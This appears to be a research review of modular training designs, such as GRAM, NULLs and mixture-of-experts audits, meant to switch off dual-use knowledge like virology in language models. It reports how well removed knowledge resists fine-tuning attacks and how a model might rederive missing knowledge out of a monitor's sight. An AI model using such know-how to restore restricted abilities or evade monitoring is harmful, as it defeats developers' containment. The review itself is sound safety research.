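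Cloud and colleagues stored the two groups in separate halves of the 32 numbers. A decoder given one half could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9, but produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. To do this, they had to combine routing with a strong penalty that pushed the 32 numbers towards zero. They describe the separation as unnatural for this task.

*Selective modularity* (2025), a research agenda by two members of the original team, uses the digits as an example of entanglement. One proposed measure of entanglement is how well a model can do one task while remaining incapable of the other. One of the agenda's main open questions is when abilities can be separated. Another question is whether two abilities are inseparable exactly when learning one helps with the other. If so, many neighbouring sciences would be very hard to separate, since students of one usually find another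 easier.

Human expertise can be surprisingly narrow, and the agenda presents this as grounds for some hope. For example, a pure mathematician may struggle to learn the programming language Python. Such cases are a reason to test common assumptions about which abilities belong together, but they are only a weak reason to expect similar narrowness in a network trained on text about nearly everything.

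For entangled abilities, Cloud and colleagues suggest confining a *disposition*, a tendency to use an ability in a certain way. A security researcher and a criminal hacker need many of the same skills, so removing the tendency to attack might be easier than removing the skills. Like training a model to withhold an answer, this does not block composition, and further training could bring the tendency back.

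The agenda also addresses the objection that a capable model could work out missing knowledge from what remains. It argues that having to do so makes the model less effective and easier to monitor. The claim about effectiveness is reasonable, since extra steps give a model more chances to make mistakes. But the model is easier to monitor only if it writes those steps down, which the best recent models often don't need to do.

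Another proposal in the agenda would make more of the steps visible by splitting a system into several agents, each with different modules switched off, that have to exchange information to complete a task. One agent might know the calendars and another the restaurant bookings. Neither could discover the party alone, and an overseer could inspect the messages between them. The agenda presents this as an open question, partly because it might make the system perform much worse.

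All these methods require someone to choose a subject before training. The California experiment gives some reason to think that routing a few central words could capture much of a subject, so the choice may not need to be precise. But two subjects may each look harmless until someone notices that they are dangerous together. If that happens after training and neither subject has its own module, the developer can't add one that already contains the knowledge, and would have to retrain the model or fall back on unlearning.

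## Training experiments with modules that can be switched on and off

Shilov and colleagues gave each of their models a single removable module. A provider with many kinds of users would need several, so that a vaccine researcher could have access to a model's virology knowledge without its cybersecurity knowledge. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio or at Anthropic, published a method for training a model with several modules, called *gradient-routed auxiliary modules* (GRAM). Several modules can be on at once, so their experiments are also relevant to whether storing knowledge in separate modules keeps a model from combining it.

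### The layer and its switches

GRAM changes only the MLP in each layer of the transformer. Beside the usual MLP, which becomes the core MLP, it adds a much smaller one for each dual-use domain. If E₁ is the core MLP and E₂ to E_N are the small ones, the layer computes

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input and each m is a switch, either 1 or 0. The core's switch is always 1. A domain's module consists of its small MLPs in all the layers, and one switch controls them all.

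Suppose the office assistant has a module for calendars and another for bookings. Ben, who may use only the calendars, gets the switch settings (1, 1, 0), while Ana gets (1, 1, 1). Each combination of settings defines a *capability profile*, the set of domains that a user's version of the model may use. Four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 profiles.

GRAM switches modules on or off without a learned router. During training, the text's label determines which modules are on, and afterwards the provider decides according to the user's permissions.

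### What the model learns from each batch

A network learns from its training text in batches. GRAM treats a batch of general text differently from a batch on a dual-use domain such as virology.

| Batch | Active while the network predicts | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, and sometimes one random module | Everything that is active |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core sometimes |

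The *core robustness* setting is the probability that a random module is switched on for general text, which accustoms the core to working with modules on. *Auxiliary spread* is the probability that the core learns from a virology batch. The *auxiliary factor* controls how often dual-use text comes up in training.

Auxiliary spread is the main difference from selective gradient masking, where the core never learned from text labelled as the forget set. In GRAM's main experiment, auxiliary spread was 0.5, so the core learned from about half of the virology batches. This gives up strict non-interference, because the virology papers affect the answers every user gets. Setting both probabilities to zero should restore strict non-interference for labelled text. The published tests vary one setting at a time, so they don't show what would be lost by setting both to zero.

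### The compute ratio

A rise in loss of 0.2 may be trivial in one domain and large in another. Roland and colleagues therefore compare each model with a baseline, an ordinary transformer trained on all the data. They record the baseline's loss on each domain about 100 times during training and fit a curve to the results:

loss after s steps = A × (s + s₀)^(−α)

where A, s₀ and α are constants fitted for that domain. Reading the curve backwards gives the number of steps at which the baseline reached any particular loss. The *compute ratio* is then

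(steps the baseline needs to match the tested model's loss) / (steps the baseline needs to reach its own final loss)

Suppose that α is 0.1, s₀ is 0, and the baseline finishes training with a loss of 2.80 on virology papers. With the virology module off, a GRAM model has a loss of 3.00, about 7% higher. Its compute ratio is (2.80 / 3.00)^(1/0.1), or about 0.50, so it predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did halfway through training.

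A ratio of 0.50 means that the model does about as well on virology as the baseline did halfway through training. A large model may already know a great deal by then, so 0.50 doesn't mean that half the virology is gone, and the ratio doesn't show which facts are missing. A ratio of 1 means the model matches the baseline, and a ratio above 1 means it does better. The compute penalty that Shilov and colleagues used is 1 minus this ratio, so their 99% penalty on biology corresponds to a ratio of 0.01.

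### Children's stories

The first test used two million synthetic children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Four topics got modules: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. Stories on the other 44 topics formed the general text. For comparison, the team trained five filtered models of the same kind, one on the general text alone and four on the general text plus one of the module topics.

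The GRAM model, with 26 million parameters, came close to all five. Its average ratio was 0.95 on topics that were switched on and 0.77 on topics that were off, compared with 0.96 and 0.78 for filtering. In one test, the model continued a story about a boy called Samuel who hears a whirring noise outside his home. Samuel met a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and saw tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

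The averages combine topics with very different results. The ratio was 0.61 with the deadlines module off. With the bygone eras module off it was 0.90, and turning that module on raised it only to 0.93. Apparently a model can learn almost everything it needs to predict stories set in the past from the other stories. Filtering also gave 0.90, so this is a limit of removing data by topic rather than of GRAM in particular.

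The same stories show what auxiliary spread does.

| Auxiliary spread | General stories | Topics on | Topics off | Topics off, after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (core never learns from the four topics) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 (core always learns from them) | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Letting the core learn more makes the model better at everything, including the capabilities it is supposed to lack. A developer has to compromise on how much the core learns, and Roland and colleagues recommend a setting of 0.3 to 0.5.

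Core robustness also has a useful middle range, between about 0.4 and 0.8, where the core worked equally well with or without a module on. At 0, the ratio on general stories was 0.98 with every module off but only 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never trained on general text and interfered. At 1, the core came to depend on having a module on, and its ratio fell to 0.79 without one.

The number of topics mattered less. When the same total amount of text was split among 20 modules instead of four, the ratio for general stories stayed around 0.88, and topics whose modules were off still scored well below topics whose modules were on.

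### Four dual-use domains

The more realistic test used 800-million-parameter models and 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The four modules were for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each domain had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general text also included ordinary scientific papers in the same format, so that a module couldn't score well just by learning how papers are laid out.

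Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering, *low-rank adapters* (LoRA) and MaxEnt. Filtering again needed five training runs for five profiles. A low-rank adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix, so it changes the model with relatively few new parameters. The team trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and trained one adapter per domain. With complete labels, this keeps strict non-interference for the same reason that Tiwari and colleagues' frozen model does. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trains a finished model to spread its probabilities evenly over possible next tokens on text from the forget set.

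The team tested whether the knowledge was really gone by fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens from each forgotten domain and taking the best result. All the figures are compute ratios averaged over five profiles.

| | General text | Domains on | Domains off | Domains off, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
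| LoRA adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt appeared to remove the most capability, but fine-tuning restored nearly all of it. Fine-tuning restored far less in GRAM, though slightly more than in the filtered models. The fine-tuning used only half a million tokens, 1.3% of what the baseline was trained on in each domain, and Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data would partly restore the capability even in a filtered model.

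GRAM's advantage over filtering on domains that were switched on is less impressive than it looks, because its auxiliary factor of 3 or 4 meant that it drew on the dual-use text several times as often as the filtered models did. The team raised the factor to make up for a weakness in how they trained the modules, a weakness that became important in the largest run. They also suggest that text from each domain improved performance on the others, which would be another sign that the domains had not stayed separate.

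Even filtering left a ratio of 0.53, whereas Shilov and colleagues' filters had brought the ratio for biology down to 0.05 or less. The difference probably lies in the data, since a large sample of educational web pages is bound to cover some virology and physics. The ratio also varied by domain. When Roland and colleagues switched on only the virology module, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. Lisp looks unlike anything in the general text, but cybersecurity papers share much of their content with ordinary computer science. A provider who switched off the cybersecurity module would in effect remove only the last quarter of the baseline's training.

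The lost quarter may still be the part that matters. In a few sample sentences, ablation raised the loss mainly on specialist words, such as "fission" and "scission" in a sentence about nuclear physics, and hardly at all on ordinary words. But these sentences were chosen as illustrations, and a model that fails to predict a technical term may still be able to do technical work.

### Missing labels

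All these tests assumed that every document had a correct label. In another experiment, with 400-million-parameter models, the team removed half the labels at random. Filtering and the adapters had to treat unlabelled text as general text. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and trained the whole model on it.

With all modules off, GRAM's average ratio on the four domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. It did slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. Roland and colleagues attribute the better removal to absorption but did not test that explanation. To get good results, they had to shrink each module from 10% to 1.25% of the width of the baseline's MLP, so the settings that suit complete labels may not suit incomplete ones.

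The advantage also shrank when Roland and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them. The ratio was then 0.76 for GRAM and still about 0.85 for the other two methods. Real labelling errors could be harder to handle than random ones, since a classifier is most likely to miss unusual documents, which the module may not have learned to absorb.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The team trained models of seven sizes to see whether domains would be harder to separate in larger models. They increased the training text from about 1 billion tokens to 99 billion as the parameter count grew. Only the profile with virology on was measured at every size, so the ratios below for removed domains are averages over the other three domains.

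| Parameters | General text, GRAM | Domains off, GRAM | Domains off, filtering | After fine-tuning, GRAM | After fine-tuning, filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 800 million | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 5 billion | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM stayed close to filtering at all seven model sizes, and both methods removed relatively more as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text, while large ones also learn things found only in the specialist text. The two largest sizes had only one run of each method, but the trend is steady across all seven.

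A larger model with its modules off is not necessarily safer. Roland and colleagues point out that the bigger models were still better at the removed domains in absolute terms. Training a 5-billion-parameter model for 42% of its full run takes roughly 6,000 times as much compute as training a 50-million-parameter model for 70% of its run. If some fixed level of skill is dangerous, a larger model could pass it even though the compute ratio falls with size.

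The improved resistance to fine-tuning needs a similar correction. The attacker always had about half a million tokens, around a fifth of what the smallest baseline was trained on in each domain but only 0.2% of what the largest was trained on. An attacker given more tokens for larger models would probably have done better.

With its module on, GRAM's ratio on virology rose to 1.51 at 5 billion parameters, having never been above 1.02 at smaller sizes. A change in training caused the jump. Large batches don't fit in a computer's memory, so the training program splits them into small pieces and adds up the gradients before changing the parameters. In the smaller GRAM runs, all the pieces in a batch had to update the same modules. This weakened what the modules learned, so the team compensated by showing them dual-use text more often. For the largest run, the team fixed this by letting different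 pieces update different modules, but kept the extra text, so the virology module learned much more than intended.

A check at 200 million parameters supports this account. Without any extra text, the new procedure raised the ratio from 0.75 to 1.11 for domains that were on and left it at about 0.7 for removed domains. The 1.51 ratio is therefore not evidence that modules become more capable with scale, but the removal result at 5 billion parameters is probably sound.

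### All four modules at once

GRAM never had more than one module on during training, except with unlabelled text. Roland and colleagues tested the 800-million-parameter model with all four switched on. The table gives their compute ratios, and brackets mark the domains that were off.

| | GRAM, virology on | GRAM, all on | LoRA, virology on | LoRA, all on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
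| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | (0.76) | 0.95 | (0.72) | 0.79 |
| Nuclear physics | (0.65) | 0.96 | (0.60) | 0.83 |
| Lisp | (0.07) | 0.84 | (0.10) | 0.84 |

The GRAM modules worked side by side with little or no loss, while the adapters interfered with one another. The team has no firm explanation. In a smaller experiment, building the modules as adapters instead of MLPs made little difference, so the cause is more likely how the model trains. Core robustness may help, because it trains the core to work with modules unrelated to the text.

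This result is discouraging for containment at first sight. Putting virology and nuclear physics in separate modules didn't stop the model from using both, and each module's contribution to the residual stream stayed readable when the other three were adding to it. Modularity by itself doesn't seem to create interference that would make it harder to combine knowledge across domains.

But the test didn't measure whether the model could combine knowledge across domains. Every passage came from a single domain, and the ratio for virology depends only on how well the model predicts virology papers. Suppose we switch on the office assistant's calendar and bookings modules together. It could predict both calendars and bookings perfectly whether or not it could combine them to work out that there is a party for Ana. To tell these cases apart, we would need questions that require both domains, which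 the earlier work on gradient routing also lacked.

Most combinations of modules are also untested. Roland and colleagues report results for six of the sixteen profiles: the one with no modules, the four with one module, and the one with all four. They report none for profiles with two or three modules.

A provider could use GRAM to prevent any answer from drawing on two particular modules together by never offering a profile that includes both. With four modules, banning one pair leaves twelve profiles. This would be as crude a composition block as the same rule in Tiwari and colleagues' design, and it would let more knowledge through because GRAM's core learns from all the domains. A user with only the nuclear physics module would still have a core that predicts cybersecurity papers fairly well.

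### Parts that work alone but not together

Experiments with other kinds of removable parts show why good scores on separate subjects are weak evidence that a model can combine them. In *Position: Pause Recycling LoRAs*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on where people live. The first might learn that Zint's spouse is Frosk, and the second that Frosk lives in Narik. The team then combined the adapters and asked questions such as where Zint's spouse lives. Accuracy stayed below 10% for base models from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models answered reliably only with a third adapter trained on the combined facts.

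They also give a mathematical reason, for a network with one layer. An adapter that teaches a single fact responds to the internal pattern that its training question produces. The longer question partly matches both patterns, so the adapters change the output by

c₁ × (Frosk − the old spouse) + c₂ × (Narik − the old home)

where c₁ and c₂ measure how closely the longer question matches each training question. The result is a blend of the two answers. Nothing in the sum passes "Frosk" on to the second adapter so that it can look up where Frosk lives. A deeper network has later layers that could do this, so the proof doesn't rule out composition in GRAM.

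The adapters may not be the cause of the failure, because Balesni and colleagues saw much the same failure when they stored both facts in one set of parameters. But their models could combine the facts when allowed to write out the steps, while Chen and colleagues' adapters did poorly even then. Chen and colleagues conclude that adapters combine only when the question closely resembles their training text. These results are some evidence that storing facts in separate parts of a model can make them harder to combine. This may not apply to GRAM, whose modules coexist much better than adapters do.

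*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast using *soft prompts*, short blocks of learned numbers placed before a frozen model's input. One block teaches the model to shift digits to the left, so 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another teaches it to swap the digits in each pair, so 66473782 becomes 66747328. When both blocks were used at once, models performed the two operations correctly at most 7.6% of the time on average. When they applied one block, wrote down the result and then applied the other, they succeeded 88% to 100% of the time.

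Some of this failure has no counterpart in GRAM, because it depends on the blocks' positions in the text and GRAM's modules take up none. Leaving an empty gap of 20 positions between a block and its input was enough to disable nearly every skill. A more relevant result comes from blocks trained next to particular partners. These blocks combined with their partners 98% of the time on one model and 95% on another. With replacement partners that performed the same operations equally well, success fell to 13% and 0.5%. The blocks had mostly learned to work with specific partners rather than with any block that performed the same operation.

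GRAM's modules don't train together, but they all train with the same core, which could serve as a common interface. Experiments could test whether it does. If it doesn't, a developer might get a composition block without having to build one, although the block would probably fail whenever the model wrote down an intermediate result.

### Millions of switchable sources

GRAM needs a separate set of parameters for every domain. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) presents NULLs, a design intended to make any one of about six million Wikipedia articles removable. Separate modules for that many articles would be impractical, so the articles share neurons, and each has its own combination of them.

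Each MLP layer has 500 *backbone* neurons, which are always on, and a pool of 8,000 *sink* neurons. An article's title seeds a random number generator, which picks 100 of the sinks. The article keeps the same 100 throughout training, and the other 7,900 are off while the model processes it. On average, each sink is used for about 75,000 articles, but two articles share only one or two sinks. Removing an article means never using its combination again, which requires no further training.

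NULLs relies on interference between articles to separate knowledge, whereas gradient routing stops the backbone from learning some things. When the model reads a fact that appears in only one article, both the backbone and that article's sinks begin to learn it. Every other article then changes the backbone, but only a small share of them change any one sink, so the sinks finish learning the fact first. As with absorption, this leaves the backbone little error to learn from, and whatever it had learned of the fact fades. When many articles repeat a fact, they reinforce it in the backbone, and it stays there.

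Ghosal and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model and tested it with fill-in-the-blank questions. They counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than plausible wrong ones. To remove an article, they switched from its sinks to those of the most similar other article. The model kept facts found in several articles but lost most facts found only in the removed one. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Two ordinary unlearning methods, gradient ascent and NPO, damaged the shared facts about as fast as the unique ones.

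The retrained model still got some facts right that had appeared only in the article removed from its training data. The team suggests that the model inferred them from other articles. If so, a model that had never read these facts recombined knowledge in the way Barez and colleagues warned about. This is only a hint, because a model can also choose the right answer over a few wrong ones through an educated guess.

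The team also grouped ordinary web pages into 5,000 clusters by topic and treated the seven Harry Potter books as one more source. With the books' sinks off, the model resisted extraction of the text about as well as a model never trained on it. Ten steps of fine-tuning undid NPO, whereas the NULLs model relearned the books no faster than the retrained model.

| | GRAM | NULLs |
|---|---|---|
| What a switch controls | A broad domain | One article or cluster of texts |
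| Number of switches tested | 4 to 20 | About 6 million |
| Does the shared part learn from restricted text? | On a chosen share of batches | Always |
| What stays after removal | Whatever the core learned | Whatever several sources repeat |
| Parts in use for one answer | Any set of modules | One source's sinks |
| Largest model | 5 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |

NULLs is better suited to removing a book at a publisher's request than to containing knowledge of a whole science. A dangerous fact that appears in ten papers could end up in the backbone unless someone grouped those papers into one source before training. GRAM's restrictions on what the core may learn are meant to prevent this. Neither team tested its method against the other's.

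NULLs limit composition because the system compares the user's prompt with every source and switches on only the sinks of the closest one. Ghosal and colleagues leave questions that span several sources to future work. At any one step, the model can't combine a fact from one article's sinks with a fact from another's, although it can combine anything in the backbone. If Ana's calendar and the restaurant's bookings were separate sources, the model couldn't draw on both at once, for the party or for anything else. It might still write down a fact from one source and then switch to the other. This limit resembles a composition block, but it exists because nobody had yet built a way to use several sources at once, and users would have good reason to want one.

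### What happens after pre-training

Neither design has been through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In this training, developers fine-tune a pre-trained model on conversations and then reward good answers. Roland and colleagues say that this could either reinforce the separation or erode it. A conversation about a vaccine may mix virology with general advice, so it is unclear which parameters should learn from it. Training on long written solutions might also teach the core to draw on several modules in turn, which a composition block has to prevent.

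In their reinforcement learning experiments, when Ward and colleagues detected unwanted behaviour, they blocked changes to the parameters they intended to keep and doubled the changes to the removable ones, so that the overall pressure to learn stayed about the same. These experiments don't settle whether a virology module made in pre-training would keep its contents through such a process.

No Claude model uses GRAM. Anthropic describes the work as preliminary in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* and is unsure whether it will ever use the method. A production version would take considerable engineering, and all the results so far measure text prediction rather than performance on practical tasks. Roland and colleagues also note that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general ones that even perfect filtering would fail, in which case GRAM would fail too.

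A reader of Roland and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong asked whether the method would still be useful once models could work out missing knowledge or learn it from a prompt. The reply was that a company running the model on its own computers could watch for users who supply large amounts of virology, and that supplying it would take those users time and computing. This defence is fair when the missing knowledge is a whole field, but weaker when it is short, like the booking for Ana's party, and it doesn't apply to a model that people can download and run themselves.

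## Audits of mixture-of-experts models

GRAM can switch a domain off because its developers built the switch in before training. Many existing models have a structure that looks similar, called a mixture of experts, in which a layer has many small MLPs and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If some of these experts held a model's knowledge of virology and others its knowledge of chemistry, a provider could restrict a finished model without retraining it, by changing how the router chooses experts.

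### How a router chooses experts

The router has a list of numbers, gᵢ, for each expert. When a token arrives at the layer, the router compares each list with x, the numbers that represent the token at that point in the network:

score of expert i = gᵢ · x

The score is high when the two lists point in a similar direction. The router keeps the k experts with the highest scores and gives each a weight proportional to e^score, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The layer's output is the weighted sum of their outputs. Some models also have shared experts, which run for every token. The router selects experts again for each token in each layer, so one sentence may pass through hundreds of different experts.

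Suppose a layer has four experts and runs the two that score highest for each token. If the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1, the first two experts run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If we mask the first expert by setting its score to minus infinity, the second and third run, again with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Masking therefore replaces an expert with the next-highest scorer, which may be able to do some of the same work.

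A provider could mask all the experts of one domain for users who lack permission, as Huang and Singh did with private experts they had added for this purpose. It could also attempt a composition block by forbidding two groups of experts from being active together. For example, whenever the office assistant's router chose a calendar expert for a token, the experts on restaurant bookings would be masked. Either rule would take little compute, but both depend on the experts belonging to domains.

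Ordinary training rewards the model for predicting text and usually penalizes it for using its experts unevenly, but nothing encourages an expert to specialize in one subject. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found that experts often specialize in a narrow operation, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than in a whole domain. If that is typical, the model processes a virology paper mostly with experts that it also uses for many other kinds of text.

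### A test on Command A+

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested the assumption on Command A+, an open model from Cohere. It has 218 billion parameters, of which 25 billion are active for each token. Its router picks 8 of 128 experts, and one shared expert always runs.

The team first ran labelled text through the model and recorded which experts it used. For each of six subjects, they grouped the 16 experts most strongly associated with that subject's text into a family. Three families were for skills (mathematics, code and general reasoning) and three were for languages (Arabic, Chinese and Spanish). They fixed the families and their expected roles before masking anything, so they couldn't choose groupings based on the results.

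They then masked one family at a time and measured the damage. A family counted as a module only if it passed two tests:

- Masking it hurt its own subject more than masking 16 random experts did. The threshold was the average of about ten random draws plus two standard deviations.
- The worst damage to another subject of the same kind (another language, or another skill) was at most one-third of the damage to its own.

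The team applied a lenient and a strict version of these tests. The lenient version used the measured values, and the strict version allowed for sampling error. To pass the strict version, a family had to meet the one-third limit even if the damage elsewhere was at the top of its 95% confidence interval and the damage to the family's own subject was at the bottom of its own. The figures below are increases in loss.

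| Family masked | Own subject | Random-expert threshold | Worst damage elsewhere | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fail | Fail |
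| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | Not reported | Fail | Fail |

Only the Arabic family passed the strict test. Masking it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic about sixfold, from 8.2 to 49. Masking any other family except general reasoning also hurt the model on that family's own subject, but it did too much damage on other subjects, or might have, given sampling error. Three families passed the lenient test, but that count is fragile because Spanish passed by only 0.002 and code failed by only 0.009.

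Masking even the Arabic family would be a poor way to turn off the model's Arabic, because it raises loss on English by 0.43, which increases perplexity by about half. Some of that increase may come from removing 16 experts, whichever they are, but a provider who masked the family would still have a noticeably worse English model.

### When the measure changes the verdict

Salomone and colleagues repeated the tests with four measures: accuracy on tasks, loss on the text of problems, loss on correct solutions, and loss on ordinary text in each language. For several families, the conclusion depended on the measure.

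Mathematics is the most important case. Masking the mathematics family left general reasoning almost intact, as measured by the loss on correct solutions. But when the team had the model solve problems, its accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on mathematics and by 11 on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions on many subjects that they used to test general reasoning. The two measures probably differ because predicting a short answer takes little reasoning, so the loss depends little on the mechanisms that mathematics and general reasoning share. A developer who checked only the loss might wrongly conclude that masking had removed just mathematics. Most of the evidence for gradient routing and GRAM also consists of losses.

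However, the accuracy samples were tiny. The model attempted 25 mathematics problems and 80 exam questions, so the drops amount to four mathematics problems and about nine exam questions. These drops are a good reason to test accuracy on a larger scale, but they are weak evidence of how entangled the two skills are.

The results for code showed the opposite pattern. Masking the code family of experts did not change the model's accuracy on 60 programming problems, but it raised the loss by 1.29 on the text of such problems and by 0.62 on the text of mathematics problems. Sixty problems are too few to show that the model can program equally well without these experts.

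The results also depended on the text used. Masking the Spanish family seemed to hurt only Spanish on one collection of translated passages, but it also hurt Arabic on Wikipedia articles. The Spanish and Arabic families share only two experts, and the team didn't establish whether those experts caused the damage.

How often the router used an expert was a poor guide to that expert's importance. When the team masked up to 32 of the experts that the router used heavily for all subjects, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by only about 11 points, with no sudden collapse. Other experts could apparently take over much of the work. Masking the experts that the router uses most for virology papers may therefore remove less virology knowledge than one would expect from the routing records.

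Salomone and colleagues think Arabic stands out because it has its own script and vocabulary, which a router can easily recognize, while skills share computation. If so, the result is discouraging for containment, because two neighbouring sciences are written in the same language and require much the same reasoning. As a pair, they are probably more like mathematics and general reasoning than like Arabic and English. But none of the six families was for a science, so the audit doesn't test this directly.

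### How far the audit reaches

The team may have found few modules because their method was bad at detecting them, so they also examined Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model with the same number of experts, in which earlier work had found separate groups for languages and tasks. They measured the overlap between two families as the number of experts in both divided by the number in at least one. In Qwen3, the average overlap was 0.60 between two languages and 0.19 between a language and a task. In Command A+, the averages were 0.49 and 0.40, so its families were much less distinct.

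The comparison is rough because the models have different depths and the team used different texts and categories. The figures for Qwen3 also describe which experts the router chose, not the effect of masking them. They show that the method can detect separate routing, but not that Qwen3's families would have passed the masking tests. The team also had no negative control, meaning a model known to lack modules.

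The main study used a version of Command A+ with its expert weights compressed to 4 bits, which might have blurred the differences between experts. Tests on the uncompressed model ruled out compression as the explanation for the results. Arabic was again the only family to pass the strict test, with an increase of 1.81, while Spanish moved from barely passing the lenient test to barely failing it.

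The conclusions rest mainly on one model, and the team measured loss on just 80 to 150 texts per subject. The team also grouped experts into families by routing alone, and another method might have revealed cleaner modules. The audit makes it unsafe to assume that a finished model has an expert group for each domain, but it doesn't show how common such groups are.

### One expert per source of text

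Developers can instead tie experts to domains during training. In an early example, *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained models on text from eight sources, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments, with one expert per source in every layer. They sent each document to the expert for its source instead of using a learned router, and trained the rest of the network, including attention, on all the text.

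The team tested what removing an expert achieves by comparing their smallest model with models they had retrained without the domain. The table gives perplexities, where higher is worse.

| Test text | Expert on | Expert off | Domain left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 |
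| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, switching off a domain's expert moved the model's performance on that domain more than four-fifths of the way to that of a model never trained on it. For medical papers, the figure was only about two-thirds. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing an expert doesn't guarantee that the content is gone from the model, because the shared parameters were also trained on it. Tiwari and colleagues later solved this problem by freezing the shared parameters.

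DEMix also suggests why users would want several experts at once. On eight new kinds of text, the largest model had an average perplexity of 21.1 when it used only the best expert for each kind, and 17.0 when it mixed the experts. For research papers about COVID-19, for instance, the model used the experts for both medicine and news.

### Experts from separate owners

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for organizations to contribute experts to a model without sharing their data. Each owner freezes a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter public model, adds a second expert to every layer, starting from a copy of the public one, and trains it on private data. The owner's data also determines the new expert's list of numbers in the router. The full model contains all the experts side by side, with their lists stacked into one router. The largest version has a public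 expert and seven others, for subjects such as news, code and mathematics, and uses four of the eight for each token.

Dropping an expert is guaranteed to remove the influence of its data, but not abilities that the model also gained elsewhere. When Shi and colleagues dropped the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, while its other abilities changed little. Most of its news-writing ability came from elsewhere, though. The full model scored 80.7 on the news-writing test, and the public model, whose training data excluded news articles, scored 76.0.

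An optional last step seems to weaken even that guarantee. After assembling the model, the team can tune the whole router on public documents that resemble each owner's data. They find these documents with a classifier trained on the private data. The news articles can therefore affect how the router uses the mathematics expert, even after the news expert is removed. This influence is probably tiny, but it breaks strict non-interference for the same reason that an ordinary learned router does. The step raised the average score on 31 tasks only from 51.3 to 52.4, so skipping it sacrifices little performance.

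FlexOlmo's most important result for composition is that the combined model outperformed the individual models. On a group of nine multiple-choice tests, it scored 70.8, compared with 68.7 for the public model and at most 64.7 for the seven specialized models. Averaging the predictions of the two most suitable models, which keeps their knowledge separate within each step, scored 68.7. Across all the tasks, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4 and the averaging method 47.6. Shi and colleagues attribute the advantage to using different experts in different layers and for different tokens.

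These tests don't establish that the model combined a fact from one expert with a fact from another. It may only have been better at finding the right expert for each part of a question. But the experts did work together, although their owners had trained them separately on data that nobody had pooled. Keeping owners and their data apart therefore doesn't stop experts from working together when each is trained alongside the same frozen public expert, as these were. In a smaller test with four experts, a version without that shared training step averaged 38.8, compared with 46.7 for the version with it.

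### Experts for kinds of thinking

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, divided a model by type of thinking instead of by subject. They made four copies of every layer of an existing model, including both attention and the MLP, and assigned them to language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. Networks in the human brain inspired this division.

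Another AI model labelled each sentence in 3,055 worked answers with one of the four types. The team trained each expert on the sentences with its label, then trained the router on the same answers. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without such labels. The experts largely kept their roles, which suggests that a small amount of labelled data can establish a division of roles that lasts through much longer training.

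Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. The effects were less distinct on broader collections of questions, because the models used more than one expert for many of them. Without the language expert, the models did much worse at almost everything.

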